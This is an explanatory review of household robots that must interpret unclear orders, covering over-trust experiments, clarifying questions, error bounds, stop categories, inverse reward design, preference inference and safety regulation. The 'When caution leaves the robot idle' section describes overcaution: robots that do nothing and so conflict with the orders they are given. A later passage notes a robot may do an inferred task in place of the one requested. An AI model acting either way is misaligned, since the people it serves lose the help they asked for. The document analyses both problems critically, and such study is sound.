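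Half of the participants saw a robot that explained itself by referring to its records, including changes made through a shared family account. These participants were more likely to think someone else had changed the information (35%, compared with 5% without the explanation) and less likely to blame the user (22%, compared with 50%). But the explanation had no significant effect on the time people chose or on how much they trusted the robot. Among those who chose one of the two times, 63% followed the robot that explained itself and 73% followed the one that didn't, a difference that could be due to chance. Showing people why a robot might be wrong therefore doesn't guarantee that they will stop following it.

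### How far to believe these experiments

The most serious objection to the fire study is that people may not have thought they were in danger. They were volunteers in a university experiment, and may have trusted the researchers, not the robot, to keep them out of a real fire. The same objection applies to the people who poured orange juice over a plant, because they were in a house that researchers had prepared. Booth and colleagues avoided this problem by testing people who hadn't volunteered for anything, but the robot was new to those people, and they might have treated a familiar one differently.

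Following the robot may also have been sensible. The smoke was in the hallway people had entered through, and they could reasonably assume that a guide robot knew of a safer exit. This doesn't explain why anyone would climb past furniture into a dark room, but only two people did that.

The small samples weaken the follow-up results more than the main one. If fewer than about 79% of people were willing to follow a robot they had seen navigate badly, there would be less than a 5% chance of all 13 doing so. In the dark-room study, four of the six people didn't leave by the safe exit, so the true share could plausibly be anywhere from about a quarter to nearly everyone. Most volunteers were college students, and a larger sample of students wouldn't show how a frail person at home would behave.

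Georgia Tech notes that in earlier simulations without a realistic emergency, people didn't trust a robot that had made mistakes. *Effect of Robot Performance on Human–Robot Trust in Time-Critical Situations* (Robinette, Howard and Wagner, 2017) describes experiments of this kind, in which people decide whether to let a robot guide them through a virtual maze. In *Modeling the Human-Robot Trust Phenomenon*, Wagner, Robinette and Howard (2019) report that their experiments partly support and partly conflict with their theory of trust.

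In *Do Mistakes Matter?*, Wald, Puthuveetil and Erickson (2024) had robots make deliberate mistakes while feeding or washing people. Some were mild, such as bringing an empty spoon, but in the worst, the spoon caught on the bowl and flung food at the person. Ten younger adults trusted the feeding robot less once the mistakes began, and their trust stayed low. With the washing robot, their trust fell and then recovered, even though the mistakes continued. Nine older adults, who tried only the feeding robot, showed no significant change in trust. The study could easily have missed a real drop in such a small group, but the older adults also tended to judge the robot on other grounds, such as its cost.

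Sarkar and colleagues found that errors had no significant effect on ratings when a robot helped people build a toy car, even though some versions of the robot failed to pick up parts or gave wrong instructions. In *Human-Robot Interaction and Perceived Irrationality*, Shill, Hakim and Dey (2024) report that 84% of participants trusted a robot more after it admitted its errors and apologised, although frequent errors lowered trust. The robot always apologised, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the apology from the effect of the whole conversation. The questions were also easy, such as how many sides a triangle has, so people could spot every error themselves.

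Most of the studies in which errors lowered trust measured trust with ratings. The fire study and Salem and colleagues' study also looked at what people did, and a robot's earlier errors had less effect on that. Distinguishing trust from reliance therefore resolves part of the conflict between the studies. A household robot's maker can't assume that a few visible mistakes will make owners careful, or that a drop in ratings proves they have started checking.

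### Teaching a robot that seems to have understood

People who overestimate what a robot has learned will stop teaching it too early. Suppose someone intends to teach until the robot sorts 95% of the dishes correctly, but overestimates its success rate by 30 percentage points. They will stop when the true rate is 65%. They will probably also stop watching the robot and miss its later mistakes.

Huang, Huang and colleagues (2019), in *Nonverbal Robot Feedback for Human Teachers*, address this by having the learner show what it believes during the lesson. When the teacher picks up an object to demonstrate where it goes, the robot predicts what they will do with it. It keeps a belief b(θ) over possible sorting rules θ and looks for the most likely action:

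$$\hat{a} = \arg\max_a \sum_\theta P(a \mid s, \theta)\, b(\theta)$$

The robot then indicates the bin it expects, moving quickly if it is confident and slowly if it isn't. The teacher still decides what to demonstrate, and the lesson takes no extra time.

Huang and colleagues tested the idea online with 87 people, who taught a virtual character to sort objects into three bins. Objects in an inner ring belonged in the nearest bin, and objects in an outer ring belonged in the bin with the same shape. Each person taught once without seeing the learner's predictions and once while seeing them. The researchers measured how far each teacher's estimate of the learner's understanding was from the learner's performance.

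The benefit depended on what the learner had believed at the start:

- If the learner was biased towards the nearest bin, seeing its predictions led people to demonstrate more outer-ring objects, and it learned better.
- If it had no bias, it learned equally well either way, but people judged its understanding more accurately when they saw its predictions.
- If it couldn't represent shape, people gave more examples and it ended up performing worse, but they judged more accurately how little it had understood about the outer ring.

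The last result matters for robots that lack a concept their owner cares about, such as whether a cup is wet, because the owner can at least find out that more teaching won't help.

One group saw a learner that always moved at the same speed, however unsure it was. They taught as effectively as the others but tended to overestimate how well it had learned the shape rule, possibly because they took the steady speed as a sign of confidence. A robot that shows its guess without showing its uncertainty can therefore cause over-trust.

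The researchers then tried the method with 17 students and a PR2, a large two-armed robot, which turned its head towards the bin it expected. They didn't explain the head movements. Nine students realised that these reflected what the robot believed, and the robot learned better from them when it moved its head. The other eight thought the robot was just watching or nodding to show it had understood, and their teaching didn't improve. Everyone taught first without the head movements, so practice could have helped in the second round, but then these eight should have improved too. Almost nobody noticed that the speed varied.

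A real robot about to put a bowl away could name the shelf it plans to use. People would be less likely to misunderstand this than a turn of its head.

### Teachers who see learning that isn't there

Teachers can also misjudge when a robot learns. Dallas, Dallas and Louie (2026), in *Bridging Teacher Expectations and Robot Learning via Coupling Dynamics*, classify teaching systems by how closely learning follows the lesson. Some robots don't learn from the lesson at all, some update once after it ends, some update at intervals, and some update continuously. Using 20 earlier studies, the paper compares the real update schedule with the one a teacher would infer from the robot's behaviour.

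In some of those studies, the robot learned nothing, but its scripted movements or responsive gaze convinced people that it was adapting. People exaggerated their actions and changed their timing to suit the robot, although this didn't affect what it did later. When a robot learned only after the lesson, teachers couldn't see what it still needed to learn and tended to repeat themselves.

A false impression doesn't always harm the data. In one of the studies, by Hou and colleagues, a robot moved to a new position between demonstrations. It didn't learn until the end, but the movement made people think variety was more important, so they gave it more varied examples. Dallas and colleagues still recommend matching a robot's signals to its actual learning. Their review is preliminary and has no new experiment. Its 20 studies came from the reference list of one earlier paper and differed in many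 ways besides when the robot learned.

The recommendation applies to robots that learn from recordings. If a manufacturer updates a robot's network only once a month, its nodding during a lesson will mislead the owner into thinking it has already learned the task. The robot could say, "I've recorded that, but I won't be able to do it until the next update."

### What people can infer from questions and silence

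A robot's clarifying question might help people judge its competence by revealing a gap in what it knows. It might also mislead them, either by making the robot seem smarter than it is or by leading them to assume it is certain whenever it doesn't ask. Several experiments designed for other purposes provide partial evidence about these effects.

Huang and colleagues' results suggest that a question will help if it contains the robot's guess. "Does this go in the yellow bin?" reveals the same belief as a glance at the yellow bin, while "Where does this go?" reveals only that the robot is unsure. But a question's form alone can impress people. Simon seemed smartest to most of Cakmak and Thomaz's participants when it asked feature questions. The researchers had scripted these questions, so the participants' impression was weak evidence of what Simon had learned.

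People can misread silence too, as when Whitney and colleagues' robot and the person each waited for the other. How much a robot's silence should reassure someone depends on how well the robot detects its own errors. Suppose a robot would get 20 of 100 orders wrong if it never asked. It asks about 15 of those 20, and about 25 of the 80 it would have got right. It stays silent on the remaining 60 and gets five of them wrong, an error rate of about 8% rather than 20%. A person would be right to watch it less closely when it doesn't ask, but anyone who watches only when it asks will miss all five errors.

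If a robot is confident when it is wrong, its silence may not indicate whether it has understood an instruction. In Ivanova and colleagues' tests, KnowNo with GPT-4 never asked a question, so it would badly mislead an owner who had learned from a better robot that silence means certainty.

Researchers could test for over-trust directly by asking people, before each action, how likely the robot is to be right, and comparing their estimates with its actual success rate. Running the test with one robot that asks questions and one that never does would show whether the questions make people's estimates more accurate. Comparing only the instructions on which neither robot asks a question would show whether asking at other times leads people to overestimate the robot's success when it stays silent.

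### When the robot believes every answer

A robot that treats every answer as true will repeat the person's mistakes. Someone else may also have changed the information the robot relies on. Wang and colleagues warn that a relative could do this by accident, or an abusive household member could do it deliberately, for example by changing the time of a medication.

Wrong answers also weaken statistical guarantees such as KnowNo's, which assumes that people always choose correctly from its prediction set. To see what happens when they don't, let ε be the highest acceptable chance that the right option is missing from that set, *h* the share of cases in which it asks, and *w* the share of its questions that people answer wrongly. If the robot's skills work, it can fail in only two ways: the right option is missing, or the person gives a wrong answer. The chance that at least one of these happens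 is no greater than the sum of their separate chances:

$$P(\text{failure}) \le \varepsilon + h\,w$$

In Ren and colleagues' kitchen test, the target error rate was 15% and the help rate was 67%. If 10% of the answers had been wrong, the limit would have been

$$0.15 + 0.67 \times 0.10 = 0.217$$

so the robot could have failed in about 22% of cases instead of 15%.

This is an upper limit because the two kinds of failure can overlap. If the right option is missing in 15% of cases and the robot asks in all of them, wrong answers add failures only in the other cases where it asks, which make up 52% of the total. If 10% of those answers are wrong, the overall failure rate is about 20%.

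If people always answer correctly, a weak language model's only disadvantage is that it asks more questions. But if 10% of answers are wrong, GPT-3.5's help rate of 86% raises the limit to about 24%, because the weaker model depends more on people.

Long tasks are even more vulnerable. If a task requires three questions and each answer has an independent 10% chance of being wrong, 27% of tasks will include at least one wrong answer, and the limit becomes 42%. People can also mislabel the examples used to set the threshold. If they mislabel 10% of them, and would mislabel new cases equally often, the right option could be missing from the set in up to 25% of cases before anyone answers a question.

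Designers could compensate by choosing a lower ε. To keep the total below 15% with a help rate of 67%, ε would have to be about 8%. But a lower ε makes the robot ask more often, which leads to more wrong answers. If the help rate rose to 80%, ε would have to be 7%. Designers also cannot safely estimate *w* from easy questions, because the robot asks mostly about unclear cases, where people are probably more likely to answer wrongly.

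### Confirming costly answers

Checking every answer would add to the burden on people, so the robot should check only when a mistake would be costly. If a second question costs *c* and catches a share *q* of wrong answers, it is worth asking when

$$w\,q\,C > c$$

Suppose 10% of the answers a robot gets are wrong, a second question catches 80% of those errors, and asking it carries a penalty of 2. Asking is then worthwhile if the penalty for a mistake is more than 25. If putting a bowl in the wrong cupboard has a penalty of 10, the robot should accept the first answer. If wrongly putting a bowl in a microwave has a penalty of 200, the robot should ask again, because the second question reduces the average penalty from mistakes by 16.

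The second question has to differ from the first. If someone chooses "the white one", the robot could ask them to point to it, or look for a microwave-safe mark underneath. It could also mention the fact that makes the answer risky, as in "My record shows that you took this tablet at six. Has your doctor changed the dose?"

A person's confirmation is weakest as evidence when they trust the robot too much. Suppose the robot is 80% sure that a tablet is due at 4 pm, as its record says, and asks, "Your tablet is at four, isn't it?" Suppose also that people say yes to a correct time in 95% of cases and to a wrong time in 68%, which is roughly how often Wang and colleagues' participants chose the robot's time over the remembered one. A yes should then raise the robot's confidence only from 80% to 85%.

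The robot can learn more by asking "When do you take your afternoon tablet?" before it reveals what its record shows. Suppose the person's memory is right 90% of the time, its errors are independent of the robot's, and the only possible times are four and five. If the two agree, their answer is about 97% likely to be right. They will disagree in roughly a quarter of cases. The person then has a 69% chance of being right and the robot 31%, so both should check the prescription.

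## Safe behaviour while the instruction is unclear

A robot holding a tablet while someone looks for the prescription has to behave safely until the answer comes. It also needs a rule for when no answer comes, perhaps because the person has gone out or doesn't know. In the Persian benchmark described earlier, a planner that was repeatedly told "don't know" eventually chose one of two keyboards arbitrarily. That was harmless, but guessing is a poor rule because a wrong choice of medicine could do harm.

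### Stopping, slowing down or doing the safe part

The simplest fallback is to stop, which the robot can do without understanding the order. This works well if nothing gets worse while the robot waits. For example, the robot can wait an hour if the order is about soup in the fridge, but not if a pan is smoking on the stove.

Slowing down reduces the harm from a collision, because an arm moving at half speed has a quarter of the kinetic energy. It also gives anyone watching twice as long to object. But it doesn't change where the robot is going, so a robot that is mistakenly taking a metal bowl to the microwave will still get there if nobody is watching.

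The robot can also carry on with whatever part of the task is reversible and right on every reading of the order. Using the earlier notation, where C(a, g) is the cost of doing *a* when the person wanted *g*, the robot may do *a* if someone can undo it and

$$C(a, g) \le k \quad \text{for every plausible goal } g$$

Here *k* is a small cost that the household would tolerate.

| Order | What is unclear | What the robot can do meanwhile |
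|---|---|---|
| "Put the bowl in the microwave" | Plastic or metal bowl | Open the microwave and clear a space |
| "Throw out the old mug" | Chipped or faded mug | Put both mugs on the table |
| "Bring me my tablets" | Which of three boxes | Fetch a glass of water |
| "Take that off the heat" | Which of two pans | Turn off both burners |

When an instruction is unclear, it is hard to decide which interpretations the robot should consider. If it considers every conceivable one, it will find an objection to every action, even bringing someone a glass of water. But ignoring an unlikely interpretation could be dangerous, so the robot should do so only when the interpretation's probability multiplied by the possible harm is small.

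Some actions are also reversible only for a while. The robot can put frozen fish back in the freezer after five minutes on the counter, but not after an afternoon. If the person doesn't answer, the robot should undo what it has started while it still can, leave things in the state the person last accepted and report that the task is unfinished. When waiting is itself dangerous and no action fits every interpretation of the instruction, the robot has to compare the expected loss from each option, as it does when deciding whether to ask.

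### Why stopping can be dangerous

A robot can stop in several ways. IEC 60204-1, the international standard for the electrical equipment of machines, defines three categories.

| Stop category | What happens to the power | Effect on a robot holding a pan |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The machine cuts power to its motors at once | The arm may sag or the gripper may open, unless brakes hold them |
| 1 | The machine brakes under control, then cuts the power | The robot may have time to put the pan down |
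| 2 | The machine brakes under control and keeps the power on | The robot can stand still and go on holding the pan |

An emergency stop, which a person triggers with a button, has to be category 0 or 1. A category 0 stop depends least on working software, so it is the best protection against a robot whose controller has failed. It is usually safe for an arm bolted to a bench.

A two-legged robot stays upright only by constantly adjusting its motors. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) is drafting a safety standard for industrial robots of this kind, and its definition includes the warning that they "could become unstable in the absence of power". A falling humanoid can hit anyone within roughly its own height. A category 1 stop is safer if the robot sits or kneels before the motors switch off. A category 2 stop keeps it standing, but a fault could set it moving again.

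Holding something creates a similar problem. The European Union's machinery law, *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), generally requires a way to isolate a machine from all its energy sources, but it lets some circuits stay connected, for example to hold parts. A spring-closed gripper would keep hold of a hot pan during a power cut, but it would also keep hold of a trapped finger.

How a robot should stop depends on why it is stopping. If it is only unsure what someone meant, it should finish any movement that it can't safely interrupt, put down anything dangerous and then wait with its power on. If a person presses the emergency button, it should make the shortest controlled stop it can without dropping what it is holding or falling on anybody.

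### Treating a stated goal as evidence

A robot has to know what its instructions leave open before it can avoid whatever would be bad on some plausible reading of them. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) proposes that a robot should treat a stated goal as evidence of what the person intended, interpreted in light of the situations the person had in mind.

In one example, an engineer named Alice programs a robot to cross open ground and reach a target. She expects only dirt and grass, so she writes a reward function that favours short routes and keeps the robot off the grass. The robot then comes to a patch of lava. Because the reward function contains no penalty for lava, a robot that takes it literally may drive straight in.

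Inverse reward design asks why Alice chose those numbers. It assumes that she was likely to choose numbers that made the robot behave well, by her real standards, in the world she was imagining:

$$P(\tilde w \mid w^*, \tilde M) \propto \exp\!\Big(\beta\, \mathbb{E}\big[\,w^{*} \cdot \phi(\xi)\,\big]\Big)$$

w̃ is the set of weights she wrote down, w\* the set she really cares about, and M̃ the world she imagined. φ(ξ) counts the features of the path ξ the robot would take in that world under w̃, such as the number of grass squares it crosses. β is how good the robot assumes she is at designing rewards. The robot uses Bayes' rule to infer w\* from w̃.

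The world Alice imagined had no lava, so every path through it crosses zero lava squares and the weight on lava drops out of the formula. The robot therefore can't learn from her reward function how she values lava, and the apparent weight of zero is a gap in her instructions.

The robot also has to account for this gap when it plans. Suppose it loses 1 point per step, and crossing a lava square is equally likely to be worth +10, 0 or −10 points. A short route takes four steps and crosses one lava square, while a long route takes eight steps and avoids it.

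| What lava is worth | Short route | Long route |
|---|---|---|
| +10 | 6 | −8 |
| 0 | −4 | −8 |
| −10 | −14 | −8 |
| Average | −4 | −8 |
| Worst case | −14 | −8 |

A robot that maximises the average still drives through the lava, because good and bad possibilities cancel out. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues instead draw a sample of plausible weights, w₁, w₂ and so on, and choose the path with the best worst case:

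$$\xi^* = \arg\max_\xi \min_i \; w_i \cdot \phi(\xi)$$

"Inverse Reward Design" describes a simulated robot whose designer didn't consider lava when writing its reward function. Because the robot is uncertain whether lava is safe, it takes a longer route to avoid it. A kitchen robot could treat a metal bowl the same way. If its owner had only plastic bowls when they taught it to heat soup in the microwave, their approval isn't evidence that they would approve of using a metal one.

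The researchers tested inverse reward design in simulated grid worlds, measuring how often the robot's route included lava. The training maps were 70% dirt and 30% grass, and the test maps also had lava on 5% of their squares. When the robots had a label for each kind of terrain, the robot using inverse reward design reliably avoided the lava, while the literal robot often crossed it.

The same method helped when two sensors agreed in training but disagreed in the test, where one misidentified lava as the target. Alice's goal could have referred to either sensor, so the robot headed for a square that both identified as the target. A robot that took the goal literally could go to the lava and count that as success.

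In a harder version, the robot had no label for lava, only 50 sensor readings for each square. When Alice defined her reward directly on those readings, the robot did about as well as before. When a classifier first labelled every square as dirt, grass or target, all the methods did much worse, because the classifier sometimes mistook lava for the target. Inverse reward design can't easily restore uncertainty that the perception system has discarded. For example, if the camera system reports an enamelled steel bowl as plastic, the robot has no reason to be cautious about it.

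These experiments involved no real designers, and the method assumes that designers' errors follow a simple pattern. It also fails if none of the reward functions the robot considers is close to the true one.

### Learning from how people left the room

People also leave evidence of their wishes in their surroundings. In *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World*, Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2019) observe that a robot usually arrives in a place that people have already arranged to suit themselves. If a vase in the middle of a busy room is intact, the people who live there have presumably been walking round it.

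Suppose Alice has crossed the room five times, and half of the equally short routes would have knocked the vase over. If she didn't care about the vase, the chance of it still being intact would be 0.5⁵, or about 3%. If the robot started with even odds that she cares, and assumes that someone who does would always avoid the vase, finding it intact should make the robot about 97% sure that she cares, even if nobody has mentioned the vase.

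In general, the robot considers everything Alice could have done before it arrived, and adds up the probabilities of the histories that end in the state s₀ that it finds:

$$P(s_0 \mid \theta) = \sum_{\text{past}} P(\text{past}, s_0 \mid \theta)$$

It looks for the reward weights θ that make this state most likely. Jeon and colleagues treat this as another implicit choice, in which the options are all the states the room could have been in. Shah and colleagues then combine the inferred reward with the one in the order:

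$$\theta_{\text{final}} = \theta_{\text{Alice}} + \lambda\,\theta_{\text{order}}$$

where λ sets how much weight the order gets.

They tested the method in five small simulated worlds, against a robot that followed its order literally and two that tried to limit side effects. One of these two penalised any change from the initial state. The other used relative reachability, one way to measure reversibility, which penalises a change if it makes other states harder to reach than if the robot had done nothing.

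| Test | Literal order | Penalise any change | Relative reachability | Infer wishes from the room |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walk past a vase | Fails | Succeeds | Succeeds | Succeeds |
| Walk past a moving toy train | Fails | Fails | Succeeds | Succeeds |
| Notice that Alice collects apples, and help | Fails | Fails | Fails | Succeeds |
| Keep the train supplied with batteries, unasked | Fails | Fails | Fails | Succeeds |
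| Avoid a vase in a part of the room Alice never used | Fails | Succeeds | Succeeds | Fails |

A safety rule of "change nothing" can fail badly, as the train example shows. The robot that penalised any change broke the train immediately, because a broken train stays where it is. The robot that inferred Alice's wishes gave no weight to the train's position, because it changed all the time, but concluded that she wanted the train intact.

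Alice's route went nowhere near the vase in the last row, so the fact that it was intact gave the robot no evidence of whether she valued it, and the robot walked over it. The robot no longer did this when it didn't know where Alice had started, because it then considered histories in which she would have had to avoid the vase. A real robot would rarely know where a person started, but the same problem could arise with a vase on a shelf that nobody ever touches.

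The robot also needs to know how long people have been using the room. It learns little if it assumes too short a time, and if it assumes too long, it still learns what to avoid but underestimates what people want done. For example, if it assumes that someone who picked two apples had a hundred steps in which to pick them, it may infer that the person has little interest in apples.

These worlds were tiny, and the researchers gave the robot the relevant features and an exact model of how its surroundings worked. A home is harder to interpret, because dirty plates may be by the sink because someone was ill, not because they want them there. Shah and colleagues acknowledge that a robot may also do the task it inferred instead of the one the person asked for.

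### When caution leaves the robot idle

Both methods can make a robot too cautious to be useful. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that a robot that avoids everything unfamiliar will avoid a pot of gold as well as lava. Shah and colleagues' robot infers Alice's wishes by assuming that she meant the room to be as it is, so its best action is often to do nothing. That conflicts with almost any order, because people give orders to change something.

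Worst-case planning also gets more restrictive as the robot considers more possible reward functions. If each one has an independent 5% chance of ruling out a given action, the action remains allowed 36% of the time with 20 reward functions and only 0.6% of the time with 100. Milli and colleagues advise giving robots more features rather than fewer, which helps a robot notice what it doesn't understand but also gives it more reasons to do nothing.

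Part of the excess caution comes from the reference point against which the robot compares its plans. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues show that a worst-case planner can change its decision if the designer merely shifts the zero point of the reward scale. If the robot compares each plan with staying where it is, it tends to stay put whenever its estimates vary widely. Comparing plans with what the robot would typically have done in training worked best in their preliminary tests, probably because the test maps resembled the training maps. *Risk-averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design* (2023), a follow-up, lists such comparisons among several ways to plan cautiously.

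Shah and colleagues suggest separating Alice's own errands from the background conditions that she wants everyone to respect. A robot ordered to go to one door should ignore the fact that she usually goes to another, but still keep clear of the vase. They haven't shown how a robot could make this separation. Both groups also suggest asking the person when the goal is uncertain or the order conflicts with what the room implies. A cautious robot would then ask first, and stay idle only if nobody replies. Staying idle can still increase the danger, for example if an elderly man has to climb on a chair to get his own tablets.

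### Limits that no instruction overrides

Some limits should hold however the robot interprets an order. Industrial robots have long had limits on speed, contact force and how close they may come to a person while moving. A separate safety controller can enforce these limits without processing language. If the robot breaks one, the controller triggers a protective stop, which, unlike an emergency stop, doesn't require anyone to press anything.

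The distance limit depends on how fast both sides are moving. If a person walks towards the robot at speed v_h while the robot moves towards them at v_r, and the robot takes t_r seconds to react and t_b seconds to brake evenly, the robot needs to start reacting at a distance of at least

$$d = v_h\,(t_r + t_b) + v_r\,t_r + \tfrac{1}{2}\,v_r\,t_b$$

Suppose the person walks at 1.6 metres per second, and the robot moves at 1 metre per second, reacts in 0.1 seconds and takes another 0.3 seconds to stop. Then *d* is about 0.9 metres. If the robot moves at 0.25 metres per second and brakes equally hard, *d* falls to about 0.3 metres. Real systems add a margin for measurement errors. A balancing robot needs even more room, because an abrupt stop may tip it over.

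These limits, like the earlier humanoid's stop when a person comes near, protect people from the robot's body but not from the results of its task. Designers can also limit tasks, for example by forbidding the robot to switch on a microwave with metal inside, but then the robot has to recognise metal.

### What the standards and the law cover

Four sets of rules matter most for these robots.

| Rule | Status | Main scope |
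|---|---|---|
| ISO 10218, parts 1 and 2 | In force since February 2025 | Industrial robots and the cells they work in |
| ISO 13482 | 2014 edition in force, replacement in final approval | Service robots for personal and commercial use |
| ISO 25785-1 | Committee draft | Self-balancing robots in industry |
| EU Machinery Regulation 2023/1230 | Applies from 20 January 2027 | Machinery sold or put into service in the EU |

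ISO (2025) published the current edition of ISO 10218 after a revision that, according to The Robot Report, took nearly eight years and added the previously separate guidance on robots that work alongside people. Part 1 doesn't apply where the public or non-working adults have access, and ISO gives service robots and consumer products as examples. ISO 13482 is therefore more relevant to homes. ISO's catalogue lists its replacement, which covers physical contact between robots and people, as a draft that reached the final approval stage on 24 July 2025.

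The humanoid standard fills a gap in industry. BSI, the British standards body, says existing standards for industrial robots and driverless trucks don't address the hazards of machines that have to balance. DIN, its German counterpart, lists a project begun in January 2026 to adopt the new standard in Europe. The draft excludes household robots, which it leaves to standards such as ISO 13482.

The Machinery Regulation will replace an EU directive from 2006. According to DGUV's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230*, a guide from the German accident insurers, manufacturers will have no transitional phase in which they can choose between the two. The Regulation excludes household appliances for domestic use that fall under the EU's rules on low-voltage or radio equipment. Whether it covers a home humanoid may therefore depend on whether the robot counts as such an appliance.

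CEMA's *The new Machinery Regulation is published*, from the European farm machinery industry, explains the Regulation's requirements for machines whose behaviour evolves. The manufacturer's risk assessment has to cover how the machine will behave after it is sold, especially where it will move and what tasks it will do. The manufacturer also has to ensure good communication with the operator, and the machine has to store data each time the software of a safety function makes a decision.

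The law firm Taylor Wessing (2023) reports that machines whose safety functions learn need a more comprehensive conformity assessment, such as an EU type-examination. Baker McKenzie (2025), another law firm, lists self-evolving safety components among the high-risk products. Learning where the cups go wouldn't by itself put a robot in this category if its protective stop never changes. The Regulation's list of definitions doesn't include "self-evolving", which may lead to disputes about borderline cases.

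*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) changed how the EU's AI Act applies to machinery. EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026) explains that the Act's technical requirements for high-risk systems will no longer apply to machinery directly, and that the European Commission has until 2 August 2028 to write them into the Machinery Regulation. Social Europe's *Simpler AI rules must not mean weaker safety for Europe’s workers* calls the interval a "two-year limbo" and objects that voluntary standards can't replace legal protection. EUROGIP stresses that the general health and safety requirements apply in the meantime.

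None of these rules appears to treat a misunderstood order as a hazard in its own right. The published scopes of ISO 10218-1, the new ISO 13482 and the draft ISO 25785-1 don't mention it. The Machinery Regulation comes closer with its requirement on communication. It also requires the information a machine shows its operator for controlling it to be "unambiguous and easily understood", but this doesn't cover the operator's instructions to the machine.

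A manufacturer could still include misunderstandings in its risk assessment. The Regulation calls for instructions for use to cover reasonably foreseeable misuse, and the draft humanoid standard covers specified kinds of it. An unclear order is foreseeable, although calling it misuse blames someone for speaking normally.

### Accidents in 2026

Makers are preparing humanoid robots for closer contact with people. In September, Agility Robotics unveiled one that it designed to work safely near people, according to Claims Journal's *Agility Unveils Humanoid That Can Work Safely Alongside People* (2026).

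Press coverage of accidents is a weak guide to how often misunderstood instructions cause harm. *This Has to Be the Most Amazing Robot Death We've Ever Seen* (Landymore, 2026) describes a Chinese robot that slammed into a wall while training for a competition. A loss of balance, a sensor fault or a bad command could have caused the crash, so it can't be counted as a case of a misunderstood instruction. A single crash also can't show how often humanoids injure people.

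Investigators can trace an accident to a misunderstanding only if they know what the person said, which interpretations the robot considered and why it chose one. The records that CEMA describes cover the decisions of safety functions, and a robot can put the wrong bowl in a microwave without triggering a safety function. A manufacturer that wanted to investigate such accidents would also have to store the instructions people give their robots at home.
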